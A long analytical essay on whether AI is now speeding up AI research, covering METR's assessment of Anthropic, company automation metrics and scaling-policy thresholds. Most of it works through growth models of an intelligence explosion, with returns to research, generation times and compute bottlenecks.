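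The tools in that trial are now far out of date, and the slowdown it found probably is too. But a later trial did not produce a reliable estimate. In February, METR (2026) reported that programmers had come to expect so much from AI that the study was missing many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably some of the keenest users. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that the new estimate was probably a lower bound on the speedup.

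METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The same problems limit how much the interviews and polls add to the November assessment. The trend in benchmark scores is better evidence that Anthropic sped up, but it cannot show why.

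### The companies' own measures

AI companies publish several figures on how much of their research AI does, but few measure speed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure counts a routine test as much as a new training method of the same length, and it omits the hours people may still have spent deciding what the code should do and checking that it worked.

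Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if they tend to overrate Claude's part in the work. Human researchers could check for this by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

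Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how much faster research had become. Claude might lead a quarter of the work because it had taken over tasks that used to delay everyone, or because researchers had given it many small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. The first would speed up research far more than the second.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

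OpenAI also rates its models on self-improvement, and reportedly rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in November 2026. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The higher rating, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A "High" rating therefore reflects how much a model helps researchers, and a model could receive it even if the company's overall progress had sped up only moderately.

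Anthropic's policy does set a threshold for speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, has two conditions for "dramatic acceleration":

- Anthropic sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
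- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up research have been close to a factor of 2 since the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

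Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, but it can determine whether a company reports that it has crossed a threshold.

METR also thought that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

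In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her view fits METR's main estimates, but Tadepalli's objection could apply to the second condition, since extra compute for experiments may be one of the "other inputs" that the policy excludes. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood under the policy.

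### Whether AI can do the research by itself

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, rather than by working entirely on its own. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

In the July 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers to investigate on their own. Both papers had been written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

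Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The authors may also have judged the agents strictly, since they had already spent a long time on the same questions and had their own answers. By the autumn, Anthropic's researchers were using newer models than Opus 4.8. Still, METR found a similar pattern on the speedrun, where the same model could work on its own for days but found only small improvements.

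The study is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because a rejected paper can still save a researcher time. If an agent codes overnight what would take a person six weeks, and the person then needs one week to find and fix the fault, the project gains five weeks. If finding and fixing the fault takes eight weeks, the project loses two. Researchers could learn which is more common by comparing the time experts need to turn an agent's rejected paper into one they would accept with the time they need to write it from scratch.

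## The conditions under which improvement accelerates

Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much research each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Economists have a standard model for this, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Several recent papers apply it to AI.

### The growth equation

In the notation that Ord uses, the model is:

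increase in *A* per year = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant for each researcher's productivity. Most of the dispute is about the exponents *λ* (lambda) and *β* (beta).

*λ* reflects duplicated effort and is at most 1. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because they repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate. *β* reflects ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0, the same labour raises efficiency by the same percentage each year. If it is 1, the same labour adds the same absolute amount each year, so going from 100 to 200 takes twice as long as from 50 to 100.

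With a fixed number of researchers and *β* above 0, percentage growth keeps slowing down. Jones suggested that growth had continued because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers. That loop took generations. AI could close it much faster, because a company with more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. If *C* is the compute it uses for research, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

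increase in *A* per year = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>

Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985, for AI researchers who improve computer hardware. The substitution assumes that AI does all the research and that more efficient software makes AI labour cheaper. The second assumption can fail, because a better training method does not always make the finished model cheaper to run.

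If compute stays fixed, the exponent of *A* determines how efficiency grows. When the exponent is 1, growth is exponential. When it is higher, the percentage growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and when it is lower, the rate falls. The exponent is above 1 when *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio is the **returns to research**, *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

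The letter *r* can cause confusion because Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 under either definition, but the two values can differ. For example, when *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio *λ*/*β* is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

### Two worked cases

Suppose AI has taken over the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2<sup>*β* − *λ*</sup> times as long as the one before.

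| Doubling | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 (*r* = 2) | *λ* = *β* (*r* = 1) | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1 (*r* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten in total | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

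When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so efficiency in the model reaches infinity by then, which is called singular growth. When *r* is 0.5, efficiency also rises without limit, but ten doublings would take 75 years.

*r* alone does not determine how fast improvement would accelerate, so two people who agree that it is above 1 could still expect very different futures. If *λ* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, *r* is again 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last and the whole series takes about 15 years.

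The equation also implies that whenever growth accelerates, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the equation's particular form. If the increase per year were proportional to *A* × log *A*, efficiency would square at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Data covering only a few doublings could hardly distinguish this form from the standard equation.

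### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* from historical data. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the chip industry, transistor counts doubled 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an *r* of about 5.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They estimate from the growth in staff and chips that research effort also triples. The ratio *r* is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is on the threshold. With the same growth in effort, the lowest and highest published estimates of algorithmic progress (1.5 and 10 times a year) would give *r* values of about 0.4 and 2.1.

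*Estimating idea production* (Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reviews more careful methods, including regression and Bayesian inference. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the evidence on AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite both for the finding that past progress in software would not have accelerated without some further feedback, which in the model's terms means that *β* is above 0. Eth and Davidson nevertheless argued that automated research might overcome these diminishing returns, which would require an *r* above 1.

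The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated a model of the loop. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress took more resources than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule one out.

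A historical estimate of *r* may also be too high for the case that matters, in which labour grows but compute stays fixed, because companies made their past progress while adding both researchers and chips. In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so an *r* of 1 for both inputs together would fall to 0.55 for labour alone.

### A calibration for 2026

People still do much of the research, so doubling AI's efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three numbers:

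- the returns to research, *r*;
- the proportional rise in research effort from a more capable AI;
- the rise in AI capability from greater algorithmic efficiency.

The product is the strength of the loop, which works much like *k* in Fermi's reactor. If it is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research to produce a further gain of more than 1%, and the acceleration sustains itself.

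They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch's data, multiplying a model's training compute by *e* (about 2.7) goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, so doubling it goes with a rise of about 4.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With *r* at 1, the acceleration sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to the newer model would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

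One estimate of how much each point has raised productivity starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point.

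On a logarithmic scale, the strength of the loop is 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half the required strength. A gain of 16 ECI points corresponds to about a 12-fold rise in training compute (*e*<sup>16/6.5</sup>). To reach the required strength, research effort would also have had to rise 12-fold, but it rose about fourfold if the staff were right.

### How reliable are the inputs?

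The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps research effort tripling every year and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times (the authors' choice) | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
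| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest published estimate would reverse the conclusion. It is meant to cover the whole process of building a model, which makes it more relevant than estimates for one stage of training. But it is also very uncertain, because companies have revealed little about their models' training compute since 2024.

Research effort may have been growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made total effort grow much faster, without a matching jump in efficiency, *r* is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much the companies spent on each input and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

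The figure of 6.5 points could be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison between models can count gains from algorithms as gains from compute. If the true figure were 4 points, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by 25%.

Treating algorithms and compute as interchangeable is also a problem because some algorithmic improvements work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* is already as large as *T*, better algorithms add nothing until *T* grows. Data from years of growing compute would show steady algorithmic progress, but that progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

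The fourfold productivity gain is probably an overestimate, because staff reported it themselves. It also covers only people's work, while research needs experiments too. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold gain in people's productivity would raise research effort only 2.1-fold, and the strength of the loop would be 0.31. The calculation also combines a productivity gain from a survey about one model with the ECI score of a different model. A fourfold gain would be worth 12% per ECI point if it came from a 12-point increase, but only 7% if it came from a 20-point increase.

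These numbers are averages, and the latest gains may be larger. Suppose research effort rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last six. The average would still be about 9% per point, but each of the last six would add about 18%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

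Anthropic's later staff polls, in which reported productivity roughly doubled within a few months, would also pass the threshold if the newer model outscored the previous one by less than about 4.5 points. A controlled trial would be better evidence than these polls. Anthropic could randomly assign research teams either the new model or the previous one and compare their progress with the same compute.

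### Hardware and the economy

The calculation treats compute as fixed. But AI could help engineers design better chips, and it earns money that companies can spend on more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled these links in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in April 2026. In their model, progress in one technology can speed up progress in others, and feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress on their own can do so together.

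Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%. Neither technology's growth would accelerate alone, because a 1% improvement in either one speeds up its own progress by less than 1%. But if software improves by 2% and hardware by 1%, software progress speeds up by 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2%, and hardware progress by 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1%. Progress in each technology speeds up by a larger percentage than the technology improved, so growth accelerates.

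These effects form a table of numbers, or matrix, and the 1.1 by which both increases grew is its dominant eigenvalue. In general, growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to three loops:

- Better AI improves algorithms directly.
- Better AI earns money for training compute and data, which make the next model more capable.
- Better AI earns money for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve algorithms.

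Acceleration depends on the combined strength of the three loops. If the direct loop had a strength of 0.56, the two economic loops would have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. This acceleration would not be strictly self-sustaining, since it would stop if the companies stopped buying chips.

The economic loops are hard to measure. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. Investors may therefore be providing money because they expect AI to improve, before it has earned anything, and they could stop if they no longer expect that. The effect on the whole economy still looks small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues left loops through the wider economy out of the calibration,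 partly because they expect them to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

### Naam's estimate

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) reached a more sceptical result using Cunningham and colleagues’ published model. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the self-sustaining level.

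If *r* is 1 and the other inputs stay the same, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that 16 ECI points multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is far less than Anthropic's staff reported but close to the lower answers in METR's survey, where people thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Much of the gap between 0.56 and Naam's range could therefore come from how much one trusts people's accounts of their own productivity.

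In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Naam supports his estimate with data on the work AI does inside companies. Extrapolations from benchmark scores put the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability at 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found. If benchmarks exaggerate research ability this much, a rise in ECI may add less to research than it seems. But a model that can complete only short tasks alone can still save an expert a lot of time, so these figures do not measure the loop directly.

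He also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against his claim. thezvi reads METR's assessment as showing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. But METR's evidence covers only one company, and strongly diminishing returns might not show up in so few months.

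Another reply to Naam is that the loop could become much stronger once AI can do all the research. In the standard model, AI labour then rises in proportion to efficiency, and the strength of the loop becomes *r*. If *r* is 1, full automation would supply the whole 5- to 10-fold increase that Naam thinks is missing. Naam expects ideas to keep getting harder to find even then, and in the model they do, because automation does not change *β*. But automation changes how much labour each improvement adds.

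In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers can check the answers. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, by working about ten times as fast and never stopping. With *λ* at 0.5, 50 times as much labour would make research about seven times as fast. Whether progress keeps accelerating after this one-time jump still depends on *r*.

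Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding more agents helps much less than most models of the loop assume. He finds that groups of agents get through many problems quickly, but that the gains from adding agents shrink very fast on harder problems and may stop altogether. This suggests a low *λ* for work that depends on a few difficult breakthroughs, but it could be higher for testing thousands of small changes to training code, which agents can do separately. Historical estimates of *r* already account for human researchers duplicating each other's work, so Naam's finding lowers *r* only if AI agents duplicate more than humans do.

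### Why progress can double in speed without sustaining itself

Suppose that a new AI tool doubles the amount of research a company can do but never gets better. Before it arrived, research effort and efficiency both doubled every year. If *λ* and *β* are both 1, progress at first becomes twice as fast. But the company uses up the easier ideas sooner, so progress is only 1.33 times as fast as before after one year, 1.14 times after two, and 1.07 times after three. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been, but it grows at nearly its old rate.

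If the tool does keep improving, a loop with a strength below 1 can raise the pace permanently, provided that outside inputs keep growing. With a strength of 0.5, each 1% of growth in efficiency from extra staff and chips leads to another 0.5% through better AI, then 0.25%, and so on. The series adds up to 2%, so efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as it would without AI. The general formula is:

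long-run pace compared with no AI feedback = 1 / (1 − strength of the loop)

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

In every row but the last, progress would slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore compatible with a loop about half as strong as it would need to be to prevent that slowdown, and with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. It fits less well with a strength of 0.1 or 0.2, unless other causes produced most of the acceleration. The comparison is rough because METR measured the capability of models, which also benefit directly from larger training runs. If those runs supplied half of the earlier progress and their contribution did not speed up, the pace of algorithmic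 progress would have had to triple for the overall pace to double, and the strength of the loop would be about 0.67.

A self-sustaining acceleration would also pass through a doubling of the pace of progress. In the worked case with *r* = 2, efficiency takes half as long to double after about 20 months, and nobody could tell from the doubled pace alone that it would keep rising. A doubling of the pace through AI counts as recursive self-improvement under the loosest definition METR (2026) lists, which requires only some feedback, but it might not count under the stricter ones.

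Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If they are right, progress should slow when that spending grows more slowly. If the loop has already passed the threshold, progress should keep speeding up without the extra chips. A company could test for this by giving one research group a fixed amount of compute for a year, along with each new AI model as it arrived, and measuring whether the group's algorithms improved faster each quarter than the last.

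## Delays and shortages that slow the loop

AI development moves in steps, because a company has to run experiments, train a model and put it to work before that model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time needed for one trip around this loop the **generation time**, and he thinks most models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it. The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as though every small gain in efficiency immediately helped to produce the next.

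He compares the loop to the howl of a microphone that is too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to notice, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. In AI research a step can last months or years, which changes the kinds of growth that are possible.

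### Solomonoff's model and Ord's theorem

Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on, is a simple case of a shrinking generation time. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double each cycle for the total time to stay finite. If the first cycle takes 24 months and the researchers in the *n*th cycle are *n*² times as fast as in the first, the cycles take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the researchers are only *n* times as fast, the cycles take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

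Ord turns this into a general theorem. A loop made of separate steps produces singular growth only if it meets two conditions:

- The improvements add up without limit.
- The cycle times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

Any loop that meets both conditions produces singular growth, but doing extremely well on one cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle multiplies ability, *A*, by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. Starting from 2, ability goes to 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. But if the cycles take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, growth is never singular, because those times have no finite sum. Growth is singular in another example, where the cycles shrink very slightly faster, as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, even though ability rises by only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on.

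But a singular loop can be slow. The first example reaches its 620-digit number in less than two years, while the second gains only about 10 points in its first decade and takes about a century to reach infinity. The theorem classifies what would happen if a loop continued forever, and a loop that is not singular could still transform the world.

### What a minimum cycle time does

If each cycle of self-improvement takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability remains finite at every date.

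If each doubling in Solomonoff's model must take at least one month, the first five take 46.5 months in total and every later one takes a month. After four years, when speed reaches infinity in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. After five years, they are 262,144 times as fast. Growth after the fifth doubling is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year.

Growth could also be faster than exponential. If ability doubled in the first monthly cycle, tripled in the second, quadrupled in the third and so on, it would be about 6 billion times higher after a year. The growth rate would still be rising, but ability would never become infinite in a finite time.

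Doubling times can hide this limit. Suppose a company trains one model a year, and successive models multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, as it does in Solomonoff's model. But the generation time is still one year, so ability cannot become infinite in a finite time. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

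### How long the cycles take

The time each generation of improvement takes depends on what AI is improving. Ord gives seconds for redesigning a scaffold, months for improving pretraining (the main stage, in which a network learns to predict vast amounts of text), and decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips.

Testing can make even the shortest cycles much longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds of scaffold changes, or roughly four hours a round. Short cycles also affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If an agent keeps redesigning its scaffold but its model never changes, Ord expects it to run out of improvements soon.

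He considers it likely that each kind of cycle has some minimum length. If each cycle also improves AI by a fixed percentage, he expects an explosion to have four phases:

- People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work, which shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
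- AI approaches a ceiling on its ability, and growth levels off.

Equations that predict singular growth could fit the second phase well and then fail completely in the third.

Experiments already take up most of the time in some research by AI agents. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that lasted about ten weeks. For roughly 90% of that time, jobs were waiting in a queue or networks were training. The agent was active for the other 10%, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about a week.

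Experiments can also account for most of the cost. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days looking for better ways to refine a model after pretraining. The campaign cost about $11,800, and running the agents accounted for 9% of that. Running them for free would have saved about $1,000. But a better researcher might have reached the same result with fewer experiments, and these figures don't measure how much that would have saved.

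### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Economists use the **elasticity of substitution**, *σ* (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up, however many researchers a company adds.

The table shows how much research effort rises when a company adds AI researchers but keeps its compute for experiments fixed. It uses the standard formula and gives researchers and compute equal weight at the start.

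| Number of researchers | *σ* = 2.58 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as many | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No gain |
| 100 times as many | 35 times | 10 times | 1.98 times | No gain |
| 1,000 times as many | 330 times | 32 times | 1.998 times | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of AI companies. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute is probably a good substitute for people. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

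Their first model counts raw compute and gives a *σ* of 2.58. Their second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. If research compute grows tenfold but the best models also need ten times as much compute, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. The second model gives a *σ* of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

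The two models therefore give opposite answers. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion with fixed compute is possible as long as the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They also tried different subsets of the data and another way of calculating the price of compute:

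| Data or method | *σ*, raw compute | *σ*, near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the optimistic model's estimate of 0.89 is on the pessimistic side of the threshold of 1, unlike its estimate of 2.58. The margin of error for 0.89 also includes 1.

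The second model has a more basic problem because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This differs greatly from the estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the ratio could affect *σ* if the size of the error changed over time, but not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs the model is supposed to compare.

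Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the evidence inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

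### Work that only people can do

A shortage of human labour could slow the loop in the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Better efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers can work only on the first group. Better capability moves tasks from the second group to the first, but without gains in efficiency the company must spread the same AI labour over more tasks. An explosion with fixed compute and staff therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

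Suppose AI can do 90% of a company's research work and the company has unlimited AI labour. If extra work on one task cannot make up at all for too little work on another, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61 (Tadepalli's central assumption), research effort could increase up to 370-fold. The remaining human work limits research in both cases because the elasticity is below 1.

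Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, to estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks. With his central figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His model holds compute fixed, so he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to better algorithms.

Each form of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Slow gains in efficiency were more often the obstacle than tasks that AI could not do.

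That conclusion depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments and training need, so even an *r* above 1 on both counts would not rule out a shortage of chips.

### Improvements that appear only in large models

Fixed compute could also limit algorithmic progress by limiting the size of models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small networks with and without the period's main improvements.

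Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested improvements made it 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. That is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements outside the experiments still gave a total gain of less than 100 times.

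Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the missing gain depended on size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. They extrapolated both trends to the compute of a leading model in 2023 and obtained these gains:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
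| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. So if companies had stopped adding compute, they would have lost much of the benefit of their better algorithms.

The biggest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million weights, while leading models in 2023 had many billions. The paper acknowledges that a small error in the measured trend could greatly change the result of extrapolating that far.

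If Gundlach and colleagues are right, historical estimates of *r* are too high for a world with fixed compute, because those estimates include gains from building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite the Gundlach estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 at the frontier. The lower rate gave a loop strength of only 0.21 in the calibration for 2026.

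In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size, as many academic laboratories already do. The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support, since its contestants made training more than 20 times as fast in two years without using more chips. However, part of that gain came from faster code, and the first version had many easy improvements left to make.

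### Cheaper and better experiments

A company short of compute can use smaller experiments to predict what will work in a large model. If a test at one-thousandth of full size is reliable, the same compute can run 1,000 tests. Whitfill and Wu include this reduction in compute per experiment in their second model, but a fixed reduction does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. It raises the number of useful experiments only once, and adding more researchers then leads to the same shortage. To remove the shortage, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

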